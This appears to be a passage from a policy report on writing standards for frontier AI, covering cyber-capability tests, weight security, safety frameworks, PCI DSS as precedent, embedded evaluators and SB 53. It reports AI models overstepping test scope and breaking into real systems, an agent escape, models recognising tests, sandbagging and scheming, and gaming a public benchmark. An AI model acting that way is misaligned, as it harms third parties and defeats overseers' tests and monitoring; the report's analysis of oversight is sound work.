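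- Benchmark: the provider runs the model, with its safeguards off, on 100 hacking tasks listed in an annex. If the model solves more than 20, the provider must add certain safeguards before release.
- Process: the provider has skilled testers attack realistic targets with the model, records how they did it, and decides under its own written policy whether to release.
- Outcome: the provider shows that three people with ordinary IT training, given the released model and a month, could not break into a typical company network.

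| Version | Room for arbitrary choices | Reproducible | About the product | Effect of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Little | Yes, with enough runs | Yes | Every new model soon exceeds the limit |
| Process | A lot, unless the clause fixes the test conditions | Partly, if testers keep good records | Mostly about the provider | The provider can replace outdated tests |
| Outcome | Some, such as what counts as a typical network | Not at a realistic cost | Yes | The goal stays useful, but evidence soon expires |

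The benchmark clause does best on the checklist and would go out of date fastest. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Two months later, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Neither set consisted of hacking tasks, but there is little reason to expect hacking tasks to stay informative much longer. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from public enquiry to citation, and a benchmark could stop being informative in that time.

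If the test became saturated, with every new model solving more than 20 tasks, the clause would still require every provider to add the safeguards. But it could no longer distinguish models that need those safeguards from models that need much stronger ones, and developers of fairly weak models would pay for safeguards that add little protection.

The benchmark clause would also be easy to cheat. Since the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access, the Commission can't keep a cited standard secret, so everyone could read the 100 tasks. A developer could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. The AI Office could keep the tasks secret, but then a developer couldn't check in advance whether its model complied, and outside reviewers couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

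The process clause avoids both problems because the provider keeps choosing new tests. It leaves far too much open, but a committee could tighten it by fixing the conditions of testing, such as the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations.

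A tester who had tried this once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If every run carries the same 21% risk, the chance of n clean runs is 0.79^n, which first falls below 5% at 13 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, the tester would need about 300. A committee could require enough runs to detect behaviour of a stated frequency, which would make sense for any model.

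Other conditions are better left out of a standard. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but has since changed. If a harmonised standard had required internet access so that laboratories could compare results, testers would have had to choose between following the standard and containing the model until the committee revised the text and the Commission cited the new edition. A clause requiring testers to verify and record what the model could reach would last longer. It would also have helped with four other incidents, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces to a misconfiguration. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the open internet and broke into real systems.

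A provider could still satisfy a process clause with little testing. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access, half the time the code of practice suggests for most evaluations. METR was open about all this, but a less careful evaluator might present similar work as a full independent test, and a loosely worded clause would let the provider count it as one.

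The outcome clause describes what the public cares about, but a provider could hardly ever prove that it had complied. Suppose 20 teams tried to break in and all failed. If each team's chance of success is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1−p)^20, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 14%. The provider would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that a team's chance of success is below about one in seven. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 teams, or 9,000 people working for a month, and the developer would probably have released another model before they finished. The committees behind aviation and industrial software standards faced the same statistical problem and settled for evidence about process.

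A committee could combine the process clause with tests that somebody else keeps up to date. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes something like this for robustness, the duty of high-risk systems to keep working when their inputs change. It argues that general standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices and go out of date. General standards would define principles and terms, and more specific ones would identify the risks of each field. A changing repository would hold benchmarks and methods, and providers could add their own.

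For cyber capability, the standard could specify the testers' skill level, the time they get and the number of runs, while the repository could hold the current tasks. The rule on known vulnerabilities in EN 18031, the radio equipment standard, is a partial precedent. But the lists behind that rule only record flaws that researchers have found, whereas adding a harder hacking task to the repository would raise the requirement for every provider. Providers would have an interest in proposing easy tasks, so the AI Office or its scientific panel would have to control which tasks are added.

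### Why weight security is easier

A committee could write much firmer rules on protecting a model's weights, because it could take most of them from the code's list of established controls. An auditor can check whether every copy is encrypted, count the people with access, and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file. These checks don't depend on how capable the model is, so a control written for this year's models will still apply to next year's.

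The stakes also justify strict rules. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that after a leak, a developer can't shut down the systems that other people build with the stolen weights.

A weight-security standard could still become outdated for two reasons. Thieves will have better AI tools each year, so the committee would need to revise its description of the attacker even if the controls stayed the same. The attacker may also be the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security alongside sandboxing among the barriers that should stop its own models from causing harm inside the company. Ordinary security standards are written for human attackers, and background checks don't work on a model that already runs on the company's servers.

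Weight security fits the checklist awkwardly if the checklist is read literally, because most security requirements concern the developer's buildings, computers and staff. But it meets the criteria that matter most for a presumption of conformity better than cyber testing does, since two competent auditors would usually reach the same verdict.

### What a committee could write now

The same reasoning sorts the other duties:

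| Subject | What a standard could fix now | What stands in the way of more |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Which facts to record, and in what format | Little |
| Incident reports | A common form and common definitions | Little |
| Evaluation reports | Test conditions, number of runs, the evaluator's access and independence | Some findings are too sensitive to publish |
| Weight security | Controls matched to a type of attacker | Attackers' tools improve |
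| Tests of dangerous capabilities | How to run them | Particular tests saturate |
| Tests for misalignment | How to report them | Models can recognise tests |
| Acceptable risk | How a developer records its decision | The level is a political choice |

Anthropic's search for the incidents described above shows how poor records can lead a developer to miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had access, and discovered a fourth incident only in August, while collecting files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. If every test log had reliably recorded whether the model could reach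 the internet, the company could probably have found all four incidents the first time.

Evaluation reports need a common format because the terms of evaluations vary widely, even when the same evaluator works with the same developer. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its risk report or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can take these limits into account only because METR disclosed them. A standard could require every evaluator to disclose such limits. The clause would be short, easy to check and unlikely to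 go out of date.

### What testers cannot yet measure

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

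The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have been either more or less reassuring. But if limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason weakens with each new release. A committee that wrote Anthropic's current methods into a standard would lock in tests that might miss the problem just as it became dangerous.

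A committee could at least specify the form a developer's argument must take. Anthropic builds its case from eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists the limitations. This resembles the safety case that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. An assessor could check that every claim has evidence behind it. But some of the supporting claims are only that a kind of misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and the assessor has no standard for judging whether that is good enough.

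Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the evidence from tests harder to interpret. To measure it, Anthropic has an investigator examine a model's internal states in transcripts of its safety audits, and a judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results from successive models. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

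These percentages don't show that the models were hiding anything. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, so the audit would make it look safer than it is. But it might also behave worse. Claude broke into real systems during the misconfigured tests after its testers had told it that nothing was real.

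Car regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions, and the EU responded by adding road tests. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it. Nobody writes evaluation awareness into a language model, so there is no code to prohibit. A standard could require developers to report how often a model detects that it is being tested, and to compare audits with monitoring of real use. However, a pass would only certify how the model behaves when it may have detected the test.

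Even a threshold that a company wrote for itself can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR, which had extensive access to private data, said that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The checklist asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but two expert teams with much the same records could still disagree about whether a model had crossed this threshold.

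### How far existing risk standards stretch

A committee could build on existing guidance. Barrett, Newman and their co-authors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted two general documents on AI risk to general-purpose models. The documents are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard. They published the first version of their adaptation in 2023 and an update in January 2025, and they aim to update it annually.

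NIST's framework has four functions: governing an organisation's work on risk, mapping the risks, measuring them and managing them. Under each, Barrett and colleagues add steps specific to general-purpose models. Before release, a developer should identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. It should also have people attack the model to find dangerous capabilities, increase the model's scale in stages, and track important risks even when nobody can measure them. It should repeat the priority steps at each major decision to proceed. The 2025 update added material on protecting model weights, on models' awareness of their situation and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test).

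The general framework can cover quite a wide range of risks. Nobody had to redesign its four functions to accommodate a risk like sandbagging. The Berkeley group could also publish a new edition without waiting for national votes. It consulted developers, academics, civil society and governments, but nobody outside the group had to approve the text.

An EU committee that borrowed this work would need to rewrite its foundations around harm to the public. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on an idea of risk centred on an organisation's own objectives, and the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it uses the same idea. Barrett and colleagues partly make this change by listing impacts on individuals, groups and society.

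The other problem is that the profile tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk but lets them choose the level. It quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should stop if "catastrophic risks are present", until the developer can manage them. But a developer that has judged its catastrophic risk to be low, on evidence that METR finds inadequate, can follow this advice and carry on. The profile also describes best practice for these models as still at an early stage.

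### Who may set acceptable risk

The argument against letting a standards committee set the level is that measurement cannot determine it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, illustrate this with an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in every thousand have the cancer, an app that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.8% of the time and misses every patient. A better app has to trade missed cancers against false alarms. Engineers can calculate the trade-off, but people's values determine how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis.

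The trade-off involves many more people with frontier models. A developer and its customers gain from an early release, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Those victims have no seat on a standards committee. The European Commission describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity" and says it has no power to interfere in the technical content, so the Commission could reject a lenient limit but not tighten it. The checklist is another reason not to let a committee set the limit, since deciding how much systemic risk the Act tolerates would mean interpreting a legal requirement.

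Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the planned standard on accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems will mostly help companies follow procedures, leaving the important choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

Leaving the standards committee out of setting risk thresholds doesn't make the decision more democratic, however, because each developer now makes it alone. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between one risk report and the next. It disclosed the changes and may have had good reasons for them, but no parliament or regulator had to approve them. A committee that included consumer groups and trade unions would be more representative, even if companies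 supplied half of its experts.

Supporters of process standards can reply that they raise minimum practice without requiring agreement on the most that developers should do. A developer that tests nothing and keeps no records would have to start, and regular reporting also seems to help careful companies find their own mistakes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Developers that publish no such reports may have similar gaps that nobody has looked for.

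A minimum standard that carries a presumption of conformity can protect a company that does no more than meet it. If a standard covered the whole duty to reduce systemic risk but required only a documented decision, a developer could document a reckless decision and still claim the presumption.

The committee can avoid this by limiting which duties the standard's annex lists as covered. For models, the annex could list documentation, incident reporting, test procedures and the security of model weights, and leave out whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer would then have legal certainty about how to test and report, but would still have to convince the AI Office that its model was safe enough to release. Developers would probably dislike this, because they most want certainty about what risk is acceptable. They would have to seek it from the Commission or legislators, who at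 least answer to the people exposed to the risk.

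## Specifications written by industry: payment cards and frontier AI developers

Companies can agree on rules without waiting for a standards committee or a legislator. An industry specification is a technical document that one or more companies write outside the formal standards bodies. The Wi-Fi Alliance's stopgap, WPA, was one. AI developers have published safety rules for their frontier models only since 2023, so there is little evidence yet of how well those rules work. The payment card companies have a longer record. They wrote a security specification in 2004 and have enforced it ever since.

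### Why the card companies wrote a standard

In 1999 Visa announced a security programme for businesses that took card payments online. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon set up their own. According to the payment company Worldpay, the separate sets of rules confused shops that accepted several brands, and losses from data breaches and online fraud called for a joint response.

Visa developed the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and released it in 2004, according to Verizon, which assesses companies' card security. In September 2006, five card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. Six card brands now sit on the council's executive committee, according to Wikipedia's *Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council*. Retailers can comment on drafts but have no seat on that committee.

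PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, such as installing a firewall and replacing suppliers' default passwords. An inspector can check many of them directly.

By June 2024 the council had revised the standard ten times, counting minor corrections. It has sometimes moved faster than the formal bodies. In 2008 it gave shops until June 2010 to stop using WEP, the broken Wi-Fi encryption that IEEE was still proposing to delete from its own standard in 2022. Researchers published an attack on SSL, the predecessor of TLS, in October 2014, and six months later the council issued a version that ordered companies to abandon SSL. But the council then postponed the deadline by two years, to June 2018. Major rewrites are slow as well. Version 4.0 came more than eight years after version 3.0, and companies had another three years to meet many of the new requirements.

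### Contracts, scanners and fines

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how a chain of contracts enforces PCI DSS. A card company admits a bank to its network only if the bank complies with the standard, and the bank gives a shop an account only if the shop shows that it complies too. Every shop fills in a questionnaire and passes a remote security scan each quarter, and the largest, with over six million transactions a year, also need an on-site audit. The card company can fine a shop whose non-compliance leads to a breach. A shop that refuses to take part can't accept cards, which few businesses could survive.

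Rahaman and colleagues tested how strict the scans were. They built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which the scans were meant to cover, and bought scans from six companies for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, and one required only three repairs. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops, using only tests that would not disrupt a working website, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

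Each shop chooses and pays its scanner, so a scanner that fails too many shops may lose business to a more lenient one. The questionnaires depend even more on trust, because a remote scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest one.

The council does try to control the scanning companies. It approves them by having them scan a test site, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing the site so that the companies can't learn the answers. It also warns companies or removes them from its list after complaints. The council can keep its tests secret because they aren't part of a public law, unlike a test in a cited harmonised standard.

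### Whether the card standard prevents breaches

In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million cards from the US retailer Target, which officially complied with PCI DSS. Vijayan (2015) reported the council's position that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company must have been out of compliance. On that reasoning, no breach could count as evidence against the standard. Vijayan also reported that Verizon found none of the breached companies in its study had fully complied at the time.

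That finding needs to be compared with the general rate of full compliance. Verizon (2019) found that only 36.7% of the organisations it assessed had fully complied in 2018. At that rate, if the standard had no effect on breaches, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant is 0.633^10, or about 1%. Ten out of ten would therefore be real evidence for the standard if investigators judged breached companies as they judge everyone else. They probably don't, because after a breach they know that something went wrong and search until they find it.

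A survey by the Ponemon Institute and the security company Imperva found fewer breaches among compliant companies, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*. Among non-compliant companies, 26% had suffered more than five breaches. Yet 88% of the respondents did not agree that compliance reduced breaches. Imperva sold security products, and careful companies may both comply and avoid breaches for other reasons. PCI DSS probably helps, since it addresses default passwords and missing firewalls, which let thieves in, but these studies can't show by how much.

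### Developers' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a frontier developer states in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without more safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) divides such a framework into two parts. The company first defines capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It then commits to adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or to halting further development or release if the safeguards aren't good enough.

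Sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the EU's code of practice now requires one from its signatories with systemic-risk models. The three earliest have changed often:

| Framework | First version | Major revisions up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | October 2024, February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 |
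| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 |

These versions came out about 7 to 16 months apart, well within ISO's 36-month limit. Fast revision makes it equally easy to correct or weaken a framework.

In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its policy on protecting model weights. The policy required stronger protection once a model reached a certain level of danger, but after the revision, that protection no longer had to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later, Anthropic announced it was applying this level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Stopping a trusted insider is very hard, so the narrower rule may have been more realistic. But a company that changes a rule just before it has to meet it is fitting the rule to what it can already do.

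Google DeepMind had already committed to making a safety case before releasing a model that reached one of its thresholds. That September, it extended the commitment to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such models can cause harm before they are released.

Critics have complained about vague thresholds since the first frameworks appeared. Pistillo cites OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and notes that reasonable observers could interpret it differently. He also notes that frameworks differ too much for outsiders to compare them, and that some no longer covered all the risks from newer models. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, though testers had since found signs of it in newer models.

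Pistillo proposes measuring "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model presumably has to understand something about its own situation before it can scheme. Developers could test for these skills earlier and with less argument about wording. He suggests that developers agree on a preliminary list through an industry group and that a body such as ISO or CEN-CENELEC then turn it into a standard. But a model might gain a dangerous ability through skills that nobody put on the list.

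Even a clear threshold needs a test that can still show whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that the company's tests of automated research had saturated and that it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These staff knew the models well, but their employer's plans depended on the answer.

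### The Frontier Model Forum

Pistillo had in mind the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's staff write its publications with experts from the member companies. In 2024 these included short papers on early good practice in safety testing and on what a safety framework should contain. In 2025 the Forum published longer technical reports on capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessors.

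The reports describe and recommend practices but set no requirements, so a Forum member that ignores one breaks no rule. They explain, for example, how to combine automated tests with expert attacks on a model, and when an outside assessment is useful. They don't set a score at which a developer has to stop, and the Forum doesn't certify or fine companies. The PCI council, by contrast, sets requirements for shops, and a bank can close the account of a shop that refuses to follow them.

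Describing practice is still useful where methods are immature, and it is quick because the members don't have to agree on a limit that one of them might not meet. In 2025 they also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities with each other. A public committee would find that difficult because it would have to decide whom to trust with the details.

### Evaluators inside the companies

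Because outsiders can't verify a framework from its published text, some developers have begun to give them access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model could not have prevented the escape in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to the paper, evaluators would have to work inside the company to detect such problems.

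On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The terms at Anthropic come from 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. Those at OpenAI come from the company and its assessors, and some apply only to the assessor named:

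| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, except for customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Agreed for each project. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | OpenAI can request delays. Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
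| Redaction | Only in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
| Disclosing limits | METR can state what access it had | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and sees the report before publication. Transluce takes no payment, and its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's executives can't withhold a bad result from it.

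*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual restriction on Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but readers still wouldn't learn that the system had been switched off.

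In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was far less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. No assessor can read the company's internal chat, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI fell short of the pledge but welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

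Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator, but its power to classify information matters. It used a wider right of redaction to redact METR's November assessment heavily, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Access has already shown outsiders something they would have missed without it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, the company considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

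Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it checks, since it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has acknowledged strong social ties to them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. These objections mean that the check lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it, but they don't make METR's findings wrong. In 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems after three weeks of trying.

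When AI developers pay their own evaluators, they create the same conflict of interest that weakened the card scanners. Anthropic defines independence as owning no shares in the evaluated company and not depending on it financially or operationally. It thinks a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and a reputation for embarrassing clients might make that money harder to recover.

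Evaluators have started to write their own rules. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. If enough evaluators refused to work on worse terms, a developer would find it harder to choose the most accommodating one. Companies that scanned for payment card security never had such an agreement, but a council could remove them from its list.

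### How SB 53 gives the frameworks legal force

Laws can make a private specification binding without rewriting it. Nevada requires businesses that take payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. When the council publishes a new version, the legal duty changes too, and no official has to review the text first. This is faster than the EU's edition-by-edition citation, but it lets six card companies change what the law requires.

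California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers more freedom than Nevada gives shops. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations. Each company must publish and comply with its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

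The framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This does not require a developer to follow any particular standard. A company could explain that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and the Frontier Model Forum's reports, and had adopted some of their advice. The law also does not define when a practice has become an industry consensus, so the Forum's members have considerable influence over what counts as one. However, if a suitable frontier standard appeared and a developer ignored it, regulators and journalists could see the omission in its framework.

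SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer promised to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons and then skipped the test, it would be breaking the law. But the developer can still change the promise. It has to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need official approval. Under this law, Anthropic could have made its May 2025 revision and published the explanation after the new model was already on sale. Large fines for breaking promises may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

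### Who pays for a strict rule

The first argument for letting developers write the rules is that they have the unreleased models, the records of failed tests and most of the people who have tried to build safeguards at this scale. A committee of outsiders would spend months learning what a developer's safety team already knows, and by then the company might have changed its methods. Companies can also work with dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak for weapons advice, that a committee couldn't circulate to dozens of national members.

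The card companies had this kind of knowledge too, but they were writing rules mainly for other businesses. Shops and banks paid for most of the new firewalls and audits, while the card companies gained from customers' trust in the network, so they had reason to make PCI DSS strict. A frontier developer has nearly the opposite incentive. If it writes a strict framework, it delays its own products and pays for its own safeguards, mostly to protect strangers.

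Competition makes leniency more tempting. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic may be right. If so, a framework that binds one company can't keep safeguards in place when they matter most, and only a rule that also binds its competitors would.

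Developers also have no duty to consult outsiders. JTC 21 at least includes trade unions and a consumer group, and it must answer public comments. Nobody outside Anthropic had a right to comment on the draft that dropped its pledge. Some developers do consult outsiders. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. But Anthropic chose SecureBio, and at the time could have vetoed or redacted its review.

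### Who could do the banks' job for AI

The card companies could enforce PCI DSS because they controlled the payment networks that shops needed and because fraud threatened their own business. Several parties could enforce a standard on AI developers, but none has both the control and the incentive as clearly as the card companies did.

Cloud providers come closest to having the card networks' power. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, and most rent at least some of them from a few companies. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could refuse to serve a developer that lacked an adequate framework or an outside assessment. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three sell models themselves. A provider that cut off a major customer would lose revenue, reduce the value of its investment and probably send the customer to another provider.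 Some developers are also building their own data centres.

Large customers, such as banks and government departments, have more choice among developers and can put conditions in their contracts. But their interests cover only part of the risk. A bank will insist that a model doesn't leak its clients' data, since a leak would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to pay extra for the same model to refuse to help a stranger make a virus. Governments buying for the public might require such safeguards, but their purchases would have to be large enough for a developer to care.

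Insurers would share in the losses, which gives them a motive that cloud providers lack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, already ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This could work for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an agent that gives customers wrong refunds, because the insurer can learn from claims and adjust its premiums. Insurers have no such record for catastrophes, and the damage could exceed what any of them can pay. In 2025, several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Developers also don't generally have to buy cover for catastrophic harm, so a developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without it. A law could make such insurance compulsory, but somebody would still have to decide how much cover is enough and who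 pays above the limit.

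## Standards work outside the EU: ISO/IEC, the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so the standards these two countries write could matter more than anything JTC 21 produces. Both countries take part in the international committee on AI, and each has a national body that can publish a text without waiting for other countries to agree.

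### The international committee

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, published a vocabulary of AI terms in 1995, according to IEC's *Decision to establish a subcommittee*. In 2017 JTC 1 set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018.

The American standards body ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael William Diab, an American appointee, has chaired it from the start. His term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. In November 2024, Canada led the working group on basic concepts, the United States the one on data, Ireland the one on trustworthiness, Japan the one on applications and China the one on computing methods (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

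The list can mislead because it shows which country appointed each officer but not who employed them. Diab was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei when SC 42 first met. Peter Deussen, who edited the risk-management standard ISO/IEC 23894, is listed under Germany but worked for Microsoft.

The table counts the time for some of SC 42's main projects from the meeting at which SC 42 approved each project or decided to ballot its members on it.

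| Document | Subject | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality of AI systems | October 2020 | June 2023 | 32 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Stages in the life of an AI system | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | April 2021 | April 2024 | 36 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1 | Data quality | October 2020 | July 2024 | 45 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's impact | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
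| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, took 38 months by the same measure. Companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for 19 months before SC 42 published the requirements for the auditors who issue them.

SC 42 has published 45 documents, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Most of the main ones define terms or describe how an organisation should work. TS 8200, which sounds closest to the problem of losing control of an AI system, mainly covers how an operator can observe a machine's state and take over from it. It would give the operator little help with a model that hides what it is doing.

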